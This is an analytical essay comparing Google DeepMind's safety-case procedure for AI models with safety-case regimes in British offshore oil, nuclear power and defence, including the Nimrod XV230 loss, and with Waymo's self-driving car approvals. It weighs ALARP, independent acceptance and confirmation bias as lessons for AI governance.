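British safety law usually requires a company to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), rather than remove it completely. The company must add a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) calls this a goal-based duty, because the company has to pass a test of reasonableness but can usually choose how.

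In its evaluation of the offshore rules, HSE selected 13 safety cases with enough data to compare the risk before and after the operators' planned safety work. The expected number of deaths across these installations fell from 4 a year to 1.19, or by about 70 per cent. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of this reduction, with each expected to have about 0.77 fewer deaths a year. The other ten averaged about 0.05 fewer each.

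To turn this into an ALARP decision, suppose the work costs £10 million per installation, each installation has 20 years left, and the operator values preventing one death at £2 million. These figures are invented.

| | One of the three old platforms | One of the other ten installations |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented per year | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Deaths prevented in 20 years | About 15 | About 1 |
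| Value of preventing them | About £31 million | About £2 million |
| Cost of the work | £10 million | £10 million |
| Cost divided by value | About 0.3 | About 5 |

The operator of the old platform clearly has to do the work. The operator of the other installation could refuse under an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, that operator and the regulator have to decide whether a cost five times the benefit is *grossly* disproportionate, and the operator has to justify refusing. The test is designed to favour safety, but its outcome still depends on estimates and judgement.

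### Defence and the loss of a Nimrod

Under Defence Standard 00-56, contractors that supply Britain's Ministry of Defence have to provide a safety case for using a system in a particular environment. Under the ministry's procedure (MOD, 2007), its project teams then use safety cases to get approvals from several authorities, some of which are internal regulators. The ministry therefore gives some of the safety approvals for equipment that it also buys and operates.

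On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and had no automatic fire suppression. The design had put fuel and hot pipes close together for decades.

RAF Nimrod XV230 had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review of the accident, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reposted summary of his findings, divides the work on the safety case into three phases. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two and the ministry's project team carried out the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly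 four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books.

Haddon-Cave found that most of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as a way to document that belief. They called it complete with 40 per cent of the hazards still open, including the one that destroyed XV230. The document did not address the lack of fire suppression around the hot pipes.

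In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the participants signed off the Nimrod safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft did not help write it, and very few of them knew it existed. They might have questioned its optimistic assumptions, since crews had reported fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s.

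In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems acknowledged failings in how it had applied its own procedures, accepted full responsibility for them, and apologized.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Many were too long, gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and went unused. Auditors tended to check whether the authors had followed the process rather than whether the argument was sound. Witnesses had made much the same complaints to Lord Cullen when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, several years before the loss of XV230. One former railway inspector told him that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

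Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended that the ministry write shorter ones in-house, give front-line staff a major role, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. He also agreed with two specialists at the University of York that a case should argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe.

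Google already follows part of this advice, because its own staff develop the safeguards and the safety case together. The Nimrod project also shows that appointing an independent adviser is not enough unless the adviser looks for reasons the system might be dangerous and someone acts on the findings.

AI companies could also make the "safe anyway" assumption. A company that has patched many jailbreaks without knowing of any serious harm may start to treat each new one as routine. Haddon-Cave called the same reaction to the Nimrod's fuel leaks "normalization of deviance".

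### Self-driving cars

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous vehicles, lists the subjects a safety case should cover. It does not specify how safe a vehicle has to be, so each developer has to set its own goal.

Waymo, a driverless taxi service owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has described its approach in more detail than most developers. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), written by Waymo researchers, defines the goal as the "absence of unreasonable risk". It divides this goal into layers and sets acceptance criteria for dangerous behaviour on the road that account for how severe a collision could be and the car's role in the conflict.

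Waymo also approves its own safety case. Before it installs new software across its fleet, staff from many parts of the company compare the software's performance with targets set in advance (Victor, 2021). They make a recommendation to the Waymo Safety Board, which gives the final approval. The board also helps resolve safety issues and approves new safety activities (Waymo, 2020).

Waymo uses twelve criteria to decide whether its cars are ready, and acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build this kind of safety case (Waymo, 2025). Its reviewers therefore have some of the same freedom as Google DeepMind's. But Waymo has named the approving body and told the public that its staff set the targets before they see the results. These steps make it harder to lower the standard to suit a launch, and neither involves an outside regulator or the release of sensitive information.

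### Google's procedure compared

| | Google (version 3.1) | Offshore oil (Britain) | Nuclear power (Britain) | Defence (Britain) | Self-driving cars (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the case | Google | Operator or owner | Operator | Contractor or project team | Waymo |
| Who accepts it | Unnamed internal function | Government regulator | Government regulator | Authorities within the ministry | Waymo Safety Board |
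| Risk standard | "Acceptable" increase in likelihood of harm | ALARP | ALARP and numerical targets | ALARP | No unreasonable risk, judged by twelve criteria |
| Independent checking | Outside experts "as needed" | Verifier for critical equipment, then the regulator | Independent verification, then the regulator | Independent adviser in the Nimrod case | Internal review across departments |
| Publication | No commitment to publish the case | Copies to the regulator and on the installation | Some cases in part | Normally none | Method and criteria |
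| Review interval | None fixed for the case | Five years at most | Usually ten years | Over the system's life | Readiness review before each fleet-wide software release |
| Penalty for breach | None in the framework | Suspension, prohibition or prosecution | Enforcement in proportion to the breach | Loss of approval | None specific to the case |

Google differs least from other industries in not publishing its safety cases. Offshore operators do not normally publish theirs either, but a regulator with the power to stop the work reads them. Google's secrecy matters more because no regulator with that power reads its safety cases.

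**Outside acceptance.** By the end of March 1995, HSE's assessors had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before their safety cases could be accepted, and another 575 that might have prevented acceptance. The operators had prepared these cases themselves and presumably thought them good enough to submit. In response to HSE's questions, they installed or modified equipment, looked for hazards more rigorously and improved the fire protection of escape routes. HSE suspected that its indirect effect was at least as large, because companies prepared more carefully when they expected difficult questions.

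Google's reviewers may ask equally difficult questions, but an offshore inspector has no stake in the platform's profits.

**A duty to keep reducing the risk.** Google's reviewers can stop once the added risk is acceptable. Under ALARP, they would have to ask whether another safeguard was worth adding. In the earlier invented example, a protected model led to 0.1 attacks a year, which was below the limit of 0.25. Suppose a further identity check would halve that number and only slightly annoy customers. Google would have to add the check under ALARP but could leave it out under version 3.1.

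ALARP would also make the comparison with rival models less important. An oil company cannot leave out a cheap fire wall just because the next platform has none. Similarly, Google could not leave out an inexpensive safeguard just because a competitor's is weak, unless the competitor's model made Google's safeguard almost useless.

Google DeepMind does not specify whether safety or innovation should take priority when the two are closely balanced. A "grossly disproportionate" standard would favour safety in such cases, and Google could adopt it without first agreeing on a numerical limit.

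Under the 2015 Regulations, an offshore operator must follow the safety procedures described in its accepted safety case, and can face criminal proceedings if it does not. It has a defence if following a procedure would have been unsafe and there was no time to revise the case. A written promise is therefore much better evidence offshore than in AI, where a reviewer has to trust the developer to keep it.

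The offshore rules also separate urgent action from changes to the safety case. When an activity significantly increases the risk of a major accident, the operator must take measures, suspending the activity if necessary, and tell the regulator within 24 hours of taking them. A material revision of the safety case then goes through a slower review, which normally takes at least three months. Google could similarly give staff a fixed time to restrict a model after a serious jailbreak and leave the longer analysis until afterwards.

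Penalties do not guarantee good conduct, though. Occidental had already paid its fine before the Piper Alpha disaster.

### The evidence that safety cases work

HSE's evaluation is one of the more detailed attempts to measure what a safety case regime achieved. It found that the new rules were having a positive effect, but much of the evidence consists of opinions and forecasts. HSE was also judging its own regulations, although it hired Aberdeen University researchers for three of the five studies to make the answers more independent.

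The researchers interviewed managers at 21 oil and drilling companies. Nine of the companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management. Most of the others mainly credited the Cullen report. Some managers thought the shock of Piper Alpha had been the biggest cause of change. These influences are hard to separate because companies had started to prepare for the regulations before they became law.

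Of 1,102 offshore workers who returned a questionnaire, 72 per cent said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks, and fewer than 1 per cent felt less confident. But more than a fifth believed that HSE wrote the safety cases, so some of this confidence was based on a misunderstanding.

The estimated 70 per cent fall in deaths should also be treated with caution, because it was a forecast from the operators' own risk models of what would happen once they had finished their planned work. HSE said that other influences had probably contributed.

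Another reason to doubt the absolute numbers is the death rate they imply for the whole industry. The 13 installations had an expected 4 deaths a year before the safety work. A member of Parliament put the number of North Sea installations at the time of Piper Alpha at 217. If the 13 were typical, the whole industry would have had about 67 expected deaths a year, equivalent to another Piper Alpha every two and a half years. Piper Alpha was the worst accident in the history of the offshore industry, so either the 13 were unusually dangerous or the models overestimated the risk. The second explanation is more likely because HSE considered the sample reasonably representative by age and type. The models could still have been useful for comparing hazards, and many managers used them that way.

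HSE estimated that companies would spend between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on complying with the regime by the end of 1995, near the bottom of the range it had forecast. Managers complained about bureaucracy, and one objected to writing separate safety cases for installations with identical designs. HSE also found that some design safety cases arrived too late to influence the project much, a problem Feakins and colleagues also see in AI.

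Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety assurance, write that nobody has established whether most safety activities, including safety cases, are effective or worth their cost. Controlled comparisons are very difficult because major accidents are rare and every plant or aircraft is different. The lack of statistics is therefore weak evidence against safety cases, but it also means that Google cannot cite a proven record in other industries to show that its own procedure will work.

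#### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of safety cases. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016), which first circulated in 2011, examines how regulators decide whether a system is safe enough and what evidence they require. Leveson's main objection is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is, and may overlook or explain away signs of danger.

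Leveson also thinks the bias can spread to the regulator, according to a summary by Andrew Rae, a safety researcher. A regulator who begins with the company's argument may adopt the company's way of thinking instead of opposing it. The Nimrod safety case closely fits her description. A document on oil and gas risk from the MIT Energy Initiative cites the Nimrod accident as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to make the system safe.

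In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) replied by asking why the same bias did not affect civil aviation. The US regulator relies heavily on manufacturers' engineers to check designs on its behalf, and Ladkin saw no sign of a serious problem there. His reply was weakened after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 and a congressional inquiry criticized conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who did this work.

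Another post to the same mailing list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, makes a better point. Some companies submit the same argument for the same equipment to an aviation authority and to a regulator that requires safety cases, and the writer saw no difference in how engineers assessed it. If that is generally true, the bias comes from asking a company to prove its own product safe, whether or not the argument is called a safety case. A second post, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), adds that a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety has many flaws. That is correct, but it doesn't help a reviewer tell which flawed arguments describe safe systems.

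Habli and colleagues reject some objections to safety cases as mistaken, such as the claim that engineers only ever write them at the end of development, but consider confirmation bias a credible concern. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists three further criticisms from the literature: too little guidance on writing a good argument, difficulty in expressing uncertainty, and dependence on a strong regulatory culture. The last is especially relevant to Google because it doesn't need a regulator to accept its safety cases.

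A company can reduce the bias by assigning someone to argue the opposite. Tim Kelly, one of the York specialists whom Haddon-Cave cites, warned that a safety case needs someone with the skill to challenge its assumptions as well as someone to write it. Google's red teams already try to break the safeguards, but they may not test the rest of the argument, such as the estimate of how many people would attempt an attack. A second team could write the strongest case against release, and the governance function could read both cases before deciding. This would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

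### How far the comparison holds

Engineers in the older industries know many of the ways their equipment fails. They have records of pipes corroding, valves failing and seals leaking, and know roughly how often each happens. An AI developer knows much less about how a new model will fail, and the model may have abilities that nobody has tested.

Severe reactor accidents, like AI disasters, are too rare to count, but nuclear engineers can still estimate their likelihood by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Google can measure parts of its own system too, such as how often a classifier misses a harmful request or how long a skilled attacker needs to find a jailbreak. But attackers read about new safeguards and look for ways around them, so last year's failure rate is a worse guide to next year's than it would be for a pump.

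Self-driving cars are an intermediate case. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers, whose crashes have long been recorded, and it can open its service in one city before moving to the next. Minor collisions also happen often enough to show whether its pre-launch estimates were about right. Google can observe minor misuse in a similar way. But it has no comparable way to check its estimate of how many people would use a model to build a biological weapon, so the first clear evidence that the estimate is far too low could be an attack.

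Long experience can mislead people too. The Nimrod's 30 years in service gave its engineers more operating data than any AI model has, and they drew the wrong conclusion from it. Haddon-Cave mainly criticized complacency, poor review and the exclusion of people who knew the aircraft. These problems can occur in any organization, however well its engineers understand the technology.

The missing data limit what Google can borrow from other industries. A precise risk figure for Argon would be much less reliable than one for an oil platform, and even the offshore figures were doubtful. But Google does not need failure statistics to name its reviewers, set targets in advance, fix a review date or promise to act within a certain time. If anything, greater uncertainty makes these measures more important, because reviewers must rely more on their judgement and bias is harder to detect.

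When offshore operators prepare a safety case, they must consult safety representatives elected by the workers, who would be in danger on the platform if the argument were wrong. The people most at risk from a misused AI model may never have used it, and they have no representative in Google's review. A government regulator could act for them, which is a reason to want outside acceptance of safety cases whatever the regulator's technical knowledge.

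The pace of model releases would be a serious obstacle to copying the offshore rule directly. Google made Gemini 4 Carbon widely available six weeks after it announced Argon, so a six-month review would have lasted longer than Argon's time as Google's newest flagship. A regulator could shorten the review, as the offshore regulator is allowed to, or accept one safety case for a family of similar models. The 2015 Regulations already allow a single case to cover several installations if the regulator approves. It would be hard to decide when a new model is different enough to need its own safety case.

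A regulator would also need enough qualified staff. When Piper Alpha exploded, the British government had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, according to the opposition's spokesman in Parliament. By 1990, the energy secretary had raised inspectors' pay by 23 per cent and still had trouble recruiting, because other employers wanted the same specialists. An AI regulator would have to compete for staff with Google and its rivals.
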